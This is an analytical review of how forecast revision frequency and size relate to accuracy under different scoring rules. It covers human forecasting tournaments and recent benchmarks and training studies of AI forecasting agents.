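Tournaments have recorded how thousands of people revised their forecasts over weeks or months. The best-known finding is that accurate forecasters revise often and in small steps. Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the ACE tournament, and most of it uses scores averaged over days. Frequent revision improves such a score even if the forecaster's judgment is no better than others', so the finding should also be tested under other scoring rules.

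### Frequent and small revisions

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 geopolitical questions, half of them open for 81 days or more.

The study measured three habits in how people revise forecasts. Frequency is the number of forecasts a person gives on a question, including the first but excluding repeats of the previous number. Size is the average change between forecasts, also excluding repeats. The confirmation rate is the share of forecasts that repeat the previous number. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that a president will leave office, enters 25% again, and then moves to 45% and later to 9%. The frequency is three, the average size is 28 percentage points, and one forecast in four is a confirmation. On average, people gave two forecasts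 per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they revised.

Atanasov and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean daily Brier score. For days before a person's first forecast, they used the other forecasters' average. They standardised the scores within each question, so a difference of 1 means one standard deviation. They measured habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question wouldn't affect both measures.

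An untrained forecaster with average habits would have a Brier score of 0.36 on the doubled scale. The table shows the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average.

| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question (1.1 or 2.8) | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Size of revisions (10 or 31 points) | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Confirmation rate (1% or 37%) | 0.35 | 0.37 |

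These are associations. Nobody randomly assigned people to revise more often.

### What freshness alone would produce

A simple model shows how much frequent revision could help if everyone had the same judgment. The model assumes that all forecasters interpret the news perfectly and differ only in how many evenly spaced forecasts they give, starting when the question opens. If p is the forecast probability, then for a fully up-to-date forecaster, p(1 − p) falls on average in a straight line from 0.25 when the question opens to zero when it closes.

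A calibrated quote has an expected Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p) at the time the forecaster gives it, and this doesn't change while the quote stands. With k quotes, the expected daily average is therefore

0.25 × (k + 1) / (2k).

| Quotes per question | First quote | Last quote | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
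| 100 | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0.126 |

In the model, a second forecast improves the daily average score by 0.06. The observed difference between people who made 1.1 and 2.8 forecasts per question was only 0.03 on the same scale. The model probably exaggerates the effect, because real news doesn't arrive so evenly and many questions start well away from 50%. Still, the observed advantage is small enough that having more recent forecasts could account for all of it.

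More specifically, the model predicts that frequency is unrelated to the accuracy of first quotes but strongly related to the accuracy of last quotes. Atanasov and colleagues found this pattern. The table shows how much the standardised score changed when a habit rose by one standard deviation. Negative numbers mean better accuracy.

| What the evaluator scores | Higher frequency | Larger revisions |
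|---|---|---|
| Every day of the question | −0.079 | +0.098 |
| First third | −0.036 | +0.101 |
| Middle third | −0.085 | +0.091 |
| Last third | −0.119 | −0.001 |
| First forecast only | +0.007 | +0.121 |
| Last forecast only | −0.181 | +0.044 |

An evaluator who scored only first forecasts would conclude that how often forecasters update doesn't matter, but one who scored only last forecasts would consider it the best sign of a good forecaster.

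Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found the same pattern among 743 people over the tournament's first two years. The number of forecasts per question correlated at −0.49 with the standardised Brier score, more strongly than intelligence (−0.22) or working in a team (−0.30). When they used only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, but the other associations remained strong. The effect of updating grew when they used only last forecasts.

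### Evidence of an advantage beyond freshness

One analysis by Atanasov and colleagues came closer to separating forecasters' judgment from the recency of their forecasts. It scored each forecast once, regardless of how many days it stood, and adjusted for how much of the question's open period had passed. After a further adjustment for the size of their revisions, frequent updaters were still more accurate by 0.08 standard deviations. Forecasts improved by 0.73 standard deviations between a question's opening and its close, so the frequent updaters' advantage was about the same as the gain from forecasting later by 11% of the open period.

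Even this may partly reflect timing. People who revise often may do so just after important news, when the question has suddenly become easier. An adjustment that assumes steady improvement over time would count the resulting gain in accuracy as skill.

Steady drift is another possible explanation. About 73% of the questions asked whether something would happen by a deadline and ended with no change. Anyone could have improved their score on these questions by lowering their forecast every week without reading the news. But frequency had nearly the same coefficient on the other questions (−0.045, against −0.053), so drift probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. The estimate for the other questions is imprecise because it comes from only 165 people. Sorting questions by outcome can also distort comparisons.

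Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions had a Brier score of 0.292 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, and those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.432. About 85% of the gap came from better discrimination, and the rest from better calibration. Fresher information and better judgment would both improve discrimination, so this breakdown doesn't show how much each contributed.

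Schuler and colleagues found that the association between frequency and accuracy depended on the scoring rule. The plain average over active days gave a different result from the rules that account for missing days. Apart from those for revision size and membership of a superforecaster team, all significant coefficients were 0.06 or smaller under every rule. These associations are much weaker than the correlations in the earlier studies, partly because Schuler and colleagues analysed scores on single questions, where luck matters more than in a person's average over a hundred questions.

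### Why small revisions predict accuracy

The finding about small revisions is more robust. Schuler and colleagues found that larger revisions went with worse scores under every rule they tried, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.28. The main exception is the last third of the time a question is open, when Atanasov and colleagues found no association.

Small revisions were mainly a sign of an accurate first forecast, probably because people who start close to the right answer have less to correct. People who made small revisions didn't follow more news links than others, but they scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, which measure reasoning rather than knowledge.

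Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each forecast path with every revision 30% smaller, and the Brier score of the last forecast became up to 4% worse. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the score by only 0.3%. By this test, people reacted slightly too little to news, so the result is no reason to shrink their revisions.

The belief-movement test suggests instead that people who made large revisions moved too much. Their squared movement exceeded its expected value by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.006 for people who made small revisions. The two results can both be right. Someone who goes from 40% to 60% and then to 30%, when the evidence supports 10%, has moved too much but still ended too close to the starting point. The tests also use different forecasts. The recalculation scored only last forecasts, so it can't show whether larger revisions would have improved the average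 score over the whole question.

### Superforecasters

At the end of each season, the Good Judgment Project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these superforecasters remained highly accurate for two years in a row, although people selected for exceptional results usually fall back towards the average.

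When forecasters stay accurate over time, that is evidence against luck, but it could partly reflect how diligently they update. Atanasov and colleagues compared random halves of each ordinary forecaster's questions and found that update frequency correlated at 0.98 between the halves, while accuracy correlated at 0.75. A ranking based on daily average scores could therefore stay stable partly because the same people kept checking the news.

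Superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their forecasts by 11 points per revision, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample. In the equal-judgment model, going from two quotes to five lowers the daily average by a fifth. Superforecasters also discussed questions in teams with other strong forecasters, so their later scores don't measure individual judgment alone.

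Among 175 superforecasters, those who made smaller revisions were again more accurate. The coefficient for revision size was 0.100, almost the same as in the main sample. The coefficient for revision frequency was −0.053, which was not statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that extra revisions bring diminishing returns. The model also has diminishing returns: the second quote improves the daily average by 0.06 and the sixth by only 0.004.

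### Old quotes in polls and markets

Out-of-date forecasts also affect comparisons between groups. The tournament included prediction markets and "prediction polls", in which people stated probabilities and researchers combined them. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, a 2017 study by Atanasov and others, found that the markets were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. The polls were more accurate than the markets when the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result.

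Suppose 100 people forecast 50%, and then news raises the right probability to 90%. If only 20 of them have updated to 90%, the average forecast is 58%, which adds 0.10 to the expected Brier score compared with a forecast of 90%. A few alert traders could already have moved a market price to 90%, so a simple average of the poll forecasts would look worse than the market even if both groups had equally good judgment.

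Dropping the 80 old forecasts makes the crowd smaller, but this usually reduces accuracy much less than keeping them would. If individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 15 points, averaging 20 forecasts instead of 100 adds only about 0.001 to the expected score.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes a similar Good Judgment method. The method averaged the most recent forecasts from selected people, weighted by past accuracy and other characteristics, and pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. The researchers chose this method after seeing the results, so part of its advantage may be luck. If they had asked everyone for a new forecast at the same time, discounting old forecasts would have made no difference, and any advantage the polls still had would have come from the other adjustments.

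### Does freshness average out?

Forecasters have debated online whether daily averages are unfair to people who seldom update. Some argued that they aren't. If someone forecasts on random days, and each forecast stands for the same expected time, then forecasts from every part of the period when the question is open carry equal weight. That person's average should therefore match the average of someone who forecasts every day. Others replied that this fails if the answer is effectively known before the question resolves, or if the right probability drifts steadily over time.

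We can test both replies with the ten-day example, where an event has a 5% chance of happening each day. Suppose the question now stays open until the evening of day 10 even if the event happens earlier, so anyone who checks the news can then raise their forecast to 100%. All three forecasters in the table have perfect judgment when they make a forecast.

| Forecaster | Average over days with a quote | Average with 50% for missing days |
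|---|---|---|
| Forecasts every morning | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Forecasts once, on a random morning | 0.142 | 0.210 |
| Forecasts once, on the first morning | 0.240 | 0.240 |

In the first column, forecasting once on a random day scores as well as forecasting every day, but this supports the argument less than it seems to, because the person who forecasts once misses the earliest days, which are the hardest. On days when both have a forecast in place, the daily forecaster averages 0.089 and the other 0.142. Starting late helps the one-time forecaster's score exactly as much as keeping an old forecast hurts it. If missing days count as 50% forecasts, the two scores are no longer equal.

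The person who forecasts only on the first morning doesn't benefit from a late start. Of the 0.098 gap between this person and the daily forecaster, 0.027 comes from failing to lower the forecast while the event hasn't happened, and 0.071 comes from leaving it at 40% after the event has happened. The replies are therefore right about this question, since failing to notice the event adds far more to the gap than failing to lower the forecast beforehand.

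One proposed remedy was to let people submit a schedule, such as a forecast that falls automatically from 40% to 5%. This works perfectly if the question resolves as soon as the event happens, because the event hasn't happened while the question is still open. If the question doesn't resolve until day 10, the schedule worsens the score from 0.240 to 0.280, because the forecast keeps falling even after the event.

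It is fair to count the advantage a forecaster gains from updating more recently if the reader will check the forecasts at random moments. But an employer who can pay both people to forecast every morning needs to know who has better judgment when both are up to date.

### Separating skill from timing

The employer could compare the two only on days when both made a new forecast. There may be few such days, and the choice of days can bias the result. If one person forecasts only after hearing that a deal is close, the comparison will include more days before a YES than before a NO. The other person, who hasn't heard the news, would then look too cautious.

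*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used item-response models, which estimate forecaster skill and question difficulty, to study which information best predicts a forecaster's future accuracy. Psychological tests were useful early in a competition, when forecasters had short track records. As results accumulated, past performance became the better predictor. The predictions also held on new data and helped to weight forecasters when combining their forecasts.

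A forecaster's record can predict future scores without isolating judgment. A record that reflects diligence in updating will predict them well if people keep the same updating habits and the new scores also favor recently updated forecasts. It may predict poorly if everyone in the new job has to forecast at the same time.

### What carries over to AI agents

The effect of old forecasts on a score is arithmetic, so it applies to AI agents as much as to people. If an agent revises every day and people revise only once after their first forecast, then under the equal-judgment model the agent scores 0.126 on a 100-day question and the people score 0.188. An agent could therefore clearly beat people on average daily score without being better at interpreting evidence. Comparing new forecasts that agents and people make at the same time, with the same news available, would remove this advantage.

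How often an AI agent revises its forecasts is a poor sign of its skill. In the tournaments, people who revised more often also tended to read more news, know more about politics and be more open-minded. But a developer can make any agent revise hourly by changing a setting, whether or not it has these qualities. The tournaments also provide little evidence about forecasters who revise dozens of times per question, since even superforecasters averaged only about five revisions.

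Revision sizes are hard to compare between agents on different schedules, because an agent that checks hourly will split the same total change into smaller steps than one that checks weekly. Rewarding agents for small steps could also make them respond too little to decisive news. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where information arrives in a few large pieces, as in clinical drug trials.

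Confirmations probably mean something different for agents too. People who re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate, perhaps because they were attached to their first opinion. An agent may return the same number because nothing relevant has happened. Its developer should still record the repeat, because it shows that the agent checked the news and that its forecast is up to date.

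## What studies of AI forecasters show

Most tests of AI forecasters score one forecast per question, and the few that record the whole series of forecasts differ in which ones they count. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field but does not rank systems across papers, because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found large gaps in what they disclosed. Several recent studies record the whole series, and their results depend noticeably on which dates are counted.

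### One quote or several

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, each agent forecasts 287 events once, as of July 1, 2026. The cutoffs fall between 2 and 184 days later, but the set includes only questions that had settled by mid-September. A question about whether something will happen by December 31 is therefore included only if it settled early, usually because the event happened. On such questions, an agent with correct probabilities would look too cautious. But the median cutoff was 62 days away, so at least half of the questions had reached their cutoffs by mid-September.

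*Hindcast* (2026) also takes one forecast per question, as of the day before a prediction market closes. If a market can close early, that date depends on the outcome, which can make even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated. The spot scores in most of Metaculus's AI tournaments avoid this problem.

It is less clear how the live benchmarks treat repeated forecasts. A benchmark can collect forecasts on one day for several future dates, or it can collect forecasts of one event on several days. Only the second method produces a forecast path. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, list both ForecastBench and their own Prophet Arena as covering several horizons. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, credit Prophet Arena, but not ForecastBench, with testing the same question at a fixed series of dates.

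Prophet Arena schedules several forecasts before each event resolves. Every model receives the same news sources and the latest market prices, so a model could do well by copying the price. Yang and colleagues explain their scores for a single forecast per event and leave the rule for combining several to an appendix. They also discard forecasts made too close to resolution. If they measure this from the time the event actually resolved, the filter makes correct probabilities look too high on questions that can resolve early only as YES.

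Halawi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test a language model's forecasts on several dates while a question was open. For a question scheduled to last 70 days, the five dates fall about 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after opening. They average the dates equally, so the first 13 days get 60% of the weight although they make up less than a fifth of the time. A platform such as Metaculus, which averages over time, would give those days much less weight. The system can therefore be compared fairly with the crowd's forecasts on the same five dates, but its average can't be compared fairly with a platform's published time-weighted score.

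### Three months of daily news

*FutureSim* gives agents more freedom than these tests. Goel and colleagues used language models to write 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles. All opened on December 24, 2025 and resolved between January 1 and March 28, 2026. On each simulated day, an agent can search the news published so far, revise any of its forecasts and see how resolved questions turned out. The agent has to come up with the possible answers itself. When asked who will become Nepal's next prime minister, for example, it gives up to five names and a probability for each.

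The score for each question, which they call the Brier skill score, is

1 − Σ (p − x)².

The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct answer, with p = 0, if the agent didn't name it. A certain and correct forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong forecast scores −1. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives 55% to the team that wins the Super Bowl and 25% and 10% to two others, and scores 0.725.

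The best model, GPT 5.5, put the highest probability on the right answer only about 25% of the time. Every other model started with an average score below zero, which is worse than making no forecasts at all. A simple case shows how this can happen. If an agent names one answer per question with probability p, and is right a share a of the time, its average score is

2ap − p².

The average score is negative if the stated probability p is more than twice the accuracy a. An agent that is right 25% of the time scores below zero on average if it states more than 50% confidence. Even GPT 5.5 gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50% in 27.4% of its incorrect final forecasts. Stronger models have appeared since, so the reported figures are out of date, but the relationship between p, a and the score still holds.

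How often an agent revised depended partly on its instructions. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped to the end without updating them, so Goel and colleagues added prompts encouraging them to revise.

### The announced score and the reported score

The prompt told agents to maximise a time-weighted score, but by the end of the simulation the main results amount to final-quote scoring.

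Both scores reward honest probabilities, but a revision on the last day determines the entire final score and hardly affects the time-weighted one. Goel and colleagues also wrote their own harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory. Its prompt listed questions due to resolve the next day as the first priority for updates, which suits the final score far better than the time-weighted one.

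The time-weighted score averages the daily Brier skill score over the days each question was open, adds these averages across questions, and multiplies the total by 100. Days before the first forecast score zero. An honest forecast has an expected score equal to the sum of its squared probabilities, which is never negative, so an agent gains nothing by waiting.

The formula divides by the number of days to actual resolution. This would normally introduce a bias, but it doesn't here because the agents can see each question's resolution date from the start and so know every weight in advance. Goel and colleagues moved each date to the earliest day on which public evidence settled the answer. This prevents agents from earning credit for reporting answers that are already public, but it may also give them a hint. For example, if a question about who will replace a minister by the end of March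 lists February 10 as its resolution date, the agent can infer that the appointment will be known by then. All the agents have the same hint, so it affects their absolute scores more than their ranking.

An evaluator could compare the two rules using the daily record of forecasts. GPT 5.5 would probably lead under either, since it started with the best forecasts and kept improving. The order of the other models is less certain. With the custom harness, their scores started below zero and ended above it, so their time-weighted scores could still be negative.

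The published curves can't replace that calculation because each day's point averages all 330 questions, including resolved ones, whose scores stay fixed. For example, a question that resolved on January 5 was open for 12 days, but its last forecast affects the curve for more than 80 days after that.

### Revising daily or starting afresh

Goel and colleagues tested whether GPT 5.5 loses accuracy by revising its forecasts instead of making new ones. It got 31.2% of 330 questions right when asked each one separately, one day before resolution, and 24.8% when it revised its forecasts during the simulation. That is a difference of about 21 questions.

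The Brier skill score didn't clearly improve, however. Goel and colleagues attribute this to how the model distributed its probabilities. The single-answer formula shows that overconfidence could cancel a gain of this size:

| Share of answers right | Stated probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 25% | 0.062 |
| 31.2% | 31% | 0.097 |
| 31.2% | 50% | 0.062 |
| 31.2% | 70% | −0.053 |

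An agent that is right more often but always says 50% does no better than the less accurate one that says 25%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose to start afresh, but one who needed reliable probabilities would have no reason to prefer that.

When the questions were asked separately, the model had no earlier forecast to hold on to, but it could also concentrate on one question at a time. In the simulation, GPT 5.5 took about 3,700 turns for 330 questions over three months, or about 11 per question. In *Forecast-Dojo*, where it faced one question at a time, it averaged 70 research calls per forecast. Lack of attention in the simulation could therefore explain much of the gap. To isolate the effect of holding on to old forecasts, an evaluator could ask each question separately twice, with the same research budget, and show the model its previous forecast in only one of the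 two runs.

### Inherited forecasts

In another experiment, every agent started with the initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved them by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 by less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly at all. None reached an average score of zero by the end, although the stronger models had scored better than zero when they started from their own forecasts. As questions resolved, the agents could see that the inherited forecasts were scoring badly.

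Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents anchored on the inherited forecasts. The prompt in the experiment's custom harness may have contributed, because it told agents not to forecast a question again from scratch unless they found specific new evidence. That instruction is sensible when the existing forecast is the agent's own, but it also discourages agents from correcting a bad inherited forecast without new evidence. Rerunning the experiment without the instruction would show how much of the anchoring comes from the model rather than the prompt.

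Questions the agents never revisited also kept the inherited forecast. Every agent revised at least once on only 46 of the 330 questions. Scores rose quickly on those 46, probably because there was strong new evidence on those questions, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. Time-weighted scoring would make all the agents look worse in this experiment, because the inherited forecasts would count for every day they remained in place.

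### Revisions without news

Goel and colleagues also ran the simulation with no new articles after the first day. GPT 5.5's accuracy on the last day was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when new articles were added. Its Brier skill score fell below zero because it kept revising its forecasts and became more confident each time. At that accuracy, an agent that names one answer scores below zero if its stated confidence is above about 36%.

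Such a drift violates the martingale property. He and colleagues found a similar but smaller drift within single bouts of reasoning. An evaluator could apply their regression to the saved paths from this run. This would test for drift more cleanly than the ordinary simulation, because little other than the model's own reasoning could have caused the revisions.

Memory also affects how agents revise their forecasts. All three models tested did worse when they couldn't write notes for later days. With notes, agents were more likely to keep a sensible forecast when a search returned only weak evidence. But some agents treated old notes as established facts and became overconfident.

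Goel and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling questions and choosing one of three runs at random for each. The shaded bands on their main chart show one standard deviation, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Choosing a run separately for each question can understate the uncertainty because it averages out effects shared by questions in the same run. For example, an agent that writes a bad lesson in its notes early on may do worse on every later question in that run.

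### The same dates for every agent

In *Forecast-Dojo*, the evaluator decides when agents forecast. The full set has 1,568 events from Polymarket, 1,338 for training and 230 for evaluation. Most of the evaluation events have more than two possible answers. Each event has three to ten forecast dates, and on each date agents can search the news published up to that day. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 797 event-date pairs, with four runs of each.

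The main results average the Brier scores of all these forecasts, on the doubled scale. An event with five dates therefore counts more than one with three, though most events have three. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, and the market scored 0.498. Access to research tools improved the scores of all 12 models.

Ye and colleagues also divide each event into an early, a middle and a late stage, average the scores within each event, and then average across events. This is close to scoring the same forecast paths under several rules. The table compares the market with the average of the 12 models when they used research tools but had no notes from earlier dates.

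| Forecasts scored | Models | Market | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 0.670 | 0.597 | 0.073 |
| All dates | 0.625 | 0.498 | 0.127 |
| Late stage | 0.606 | 0.438 | 0.168 |

The market's lead more than doubles between the early and late stages, so an evaluator who scored only the last forecasts would conclude that the models were far behind, even though their first forecasts were fairly close. Yang and colleagues likewise found that models took in information more slowly than markets as resolution approached. Traders can use sources that the news archive lacks, such as social media and live broadcasts, and these probably matter most near the end, so the late gap doesn't show that the models reason worse about the same evidence.

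The choice of dates may also widen the gap. Ye and colleagues divide each event's history into equal periods and choose one day from each, giving 70% of the weight to how far the market price moved that day and 30% to the volume of news. The chosen days therefore tend to be ones when the market had just reacted to something. If the relevant articles reached the archive a day later, the agents would look particularly slow. A time-weighted score based on forecasts from every day would include more quiet days, when being a day behind the news has little effect on an agent's score.

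### Whether forecasts improve when there is news

The models improved more when there was more new evidence. Ye and colleagues had agents keep a notebook of dated evidence, and measured new evidence by counting the entries that other models had dated between one forecast and the next. The average Brier score improved by 0.071 in the quarter of steps with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. Without research tools, the models' scores hardly changed at any stage.

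Models that recorded more of the new evidence tended to improve more between their first and last forecasts. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation with improvement was 0.74 for the amount of new evidence recorded and 0.31 for the number of searches. These correlations are imprecise because there are only 12 models, and a slightly different way of matching answers lowers the 0.74 to 0.60.

Scores can improve even when the revisions are the wrong size. Under the belief-movement test, the average improvement should equal the average squared revision. If the squared revisions in the quarter with the most news averaged 0.15, for example, an improvement of 0.071 would mean that the models had moved too much or too randomly. The saved forecasts would allow this test. They would also show how much of the movement was noise, because each model made four forecasts for each date with access to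 the same articles. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) addresses the same issue by testing the direction and size of each update after new evidence.

An evaluator could also use the saved forecasts to score only the first or last date, or to give every event equal weight. A true time-weighted score would be harder to obtain, because carrying each forecast forward to the next date would penalise agents for days when they could not revise.

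### Selecting events by their outcomes

Some filters in *Forecast-Dojo* depend on how events turned out. The largest keeps an event only if the contract for the correct answer traded enough. If an obscure candidate won an election after hardly anyone had traded that candidate's contract, the filter would drop the election. This makes surprises rarer among events with several possible answers. The filter reduced the pool of possible evaluation events from 7,590 to 423, mostly because few markets trade heavily, so it's impossible to tell from the totals how many surprises it removed.

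Another filter drops an event if the market's average probability for the correct answer was about 95% or higher. An event can stay if the market price implied a 97% chance of an answer that turned out to be wrong. The remaining events with near-certain prices are therefore mainly ones where the market was wrong, so a calibrated forecaster would appear overconfident on them. A related filter drops events with modest price movements unless the price moved mainly towards the correct answer, which can exaggerate how much forecasts improve over time. Together, these two filters removed another 45 events.

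The filters partly offset one another, and their net effect is unknown. They most affect calibration and absolute scores. Comparisons between models on the same events are more reliable, although removing confident successes still favours cautious models. Applying the same thresholds to all the contracts, using prices from before the first forecast date, would avoid the problem.

### Carrying notes forward

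Ye and colleagues compared agents that started from scratch on each date with agents that also received the notebook from their previous forecast. The notebook contains the agent's current assessment, the evidence for it and any open questions. Receiving the notebook improved the average Brier score for six models and worsened it for the other six.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 with the notebook, mostly because the model gave usable forecasts more often. Without the notebook, 4.5% of its forecasts were missing or unusable, compared with 0.5% with it. Ye and colleagues replace an unusable forecast with equal probabilities for every answer, which usually scores badly. When they compared only cases where both versions gave a usable forecast, the score was 0.001 worse with the notebook.

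The notebook reduced the cost per forecast for all five proprietary models, by a median of 24%. For GPT-5.5, the cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90.

The agents may have revised their forecasts differently even if their average scores are equal. A notebook could reduce random changes between dates but also make an agent update too little, and these effects could cancel out in the Brier score. Comparing belief movement and the Martingale Score with and without the notebook would separate the two effects.

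In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe another design, an agent called Milkyway that returns to open questions and compares its new reasoning with its old. It then updates a short list of guidance, such as which factors to track and which sources to verify. The list excludes predicted answers and raw evidence, so it gives the agent no earlier number to anchor on. The agent may still learn false lessons from its own changes of mind, because a forecast that falls from 60% to 30% after unexpected news was not necessarily wrong at 60%.

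### Training on several dates

The choice of dates also affects how useful a training method appears. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on the *Forecast-Dojo* training events, one with a single forecast date per event and the other with several. The reward on each date was a Brier score. On the evaluation events, the untrained model scored 0.731, the single-date version 0.668 and the multi-date version 0.626.

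| Time before settlement | Advantage of training on several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7–14 days | 0.051 |
| 3–7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

An evaluator who scored only forecasts from the last three days would find less than a quarter of the benefit seen at the longest lead times.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the trained model improved by finding better evidence or by interpreting it better. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had several models forecast from each set without doing further research. Every model scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. When both used the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The same method could show whether an agent that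 revises hourly has better judgment than one that revises weekly or only has more recent news.

A proper score can still encourage exaggerated forecasts if the training method rescales it. GRPO, a common training method, has the model make several attempts at a question and compares each attempt's reward with the average. The standard version divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on the outcome, so YES and NO outcomes get different weights.

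For example, suppose the attempts all fall close to 70%. A small change in the quote then changes the Brier score by an amount proportional to 0.3 if the answer is YES and 0.7 if it is NO. Dividing by these amounts gives YES 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times the weight of NO. If the true probability is 70%, the true odds are 2.33 to 1, and the weighting raises the odds of the best quote to 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44 to 1, a probability of about 84%. The weights become more unequal as the model's quotes rise.

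Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this result for questions with any number of answers. In their experiments, the division made the forecasts too extreme, and leaving it out fixed the problem. The division worsened both Brier and log scores but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right.

### Revisions within one research session

Some agents revise a forecast many times before submitting it. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an agent keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and updates both after each step of its research. The agent outperformed the leading methods on 400 ForecastBench questions. Replacing the model's own judgment with Bayes' rule, applied to likelihoods the model had estimated, made the forecasts less accurate, which suggests that those estimates were poor.

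Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, use a similar design for DeepForecaster, a pair of trained models with 35 billion parameters each. About four times per session, the agent condenses its research into a summary that includes its current probabilities, and the software deletes the raw search results. During training, another model graded each stage of the research without knowing the outcome, and marked down probability changes that the evidence didn't support.

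The results are based only on the final probability. The better version of DeepForecaster had a Brier score of 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions and 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, where the market scored 0.134. The best of the larger models scored 0.153 on the Polymarket questions, and the difference between it and DeepForecaster could easily be due to chance. All 26 forecasts that DeepForecaster made with more than 90% confidence were correct, but an agent that was right 95% of the time would get all 26 right about a quarter of the time.

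Chai and colleagues report that forecasts generally improved between the first and last summaries. This shows that further research helped, but because everything happened in one session, it doesn't show whether the agent could respond well to later news. *FutureSim* and *Forecast-Dojo* test that ability by moving the date forward.

Within a research session, it is reasonable to score only the agent's final forecast, because nobody relies on the provisional ones. Weighting each forecast by how long it stood would penalise an agent for recording a rough first estimate and reward it for finishing the early stages of its research quickly. The sequence of provisional forecasts can still reveal faults that the final score misses. Chai and colleagues reviewed 150 research sessions on 30 questions and found that agents reached the right outcome about as often in sessions with errors as in sessions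 without them. These errors included overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability.
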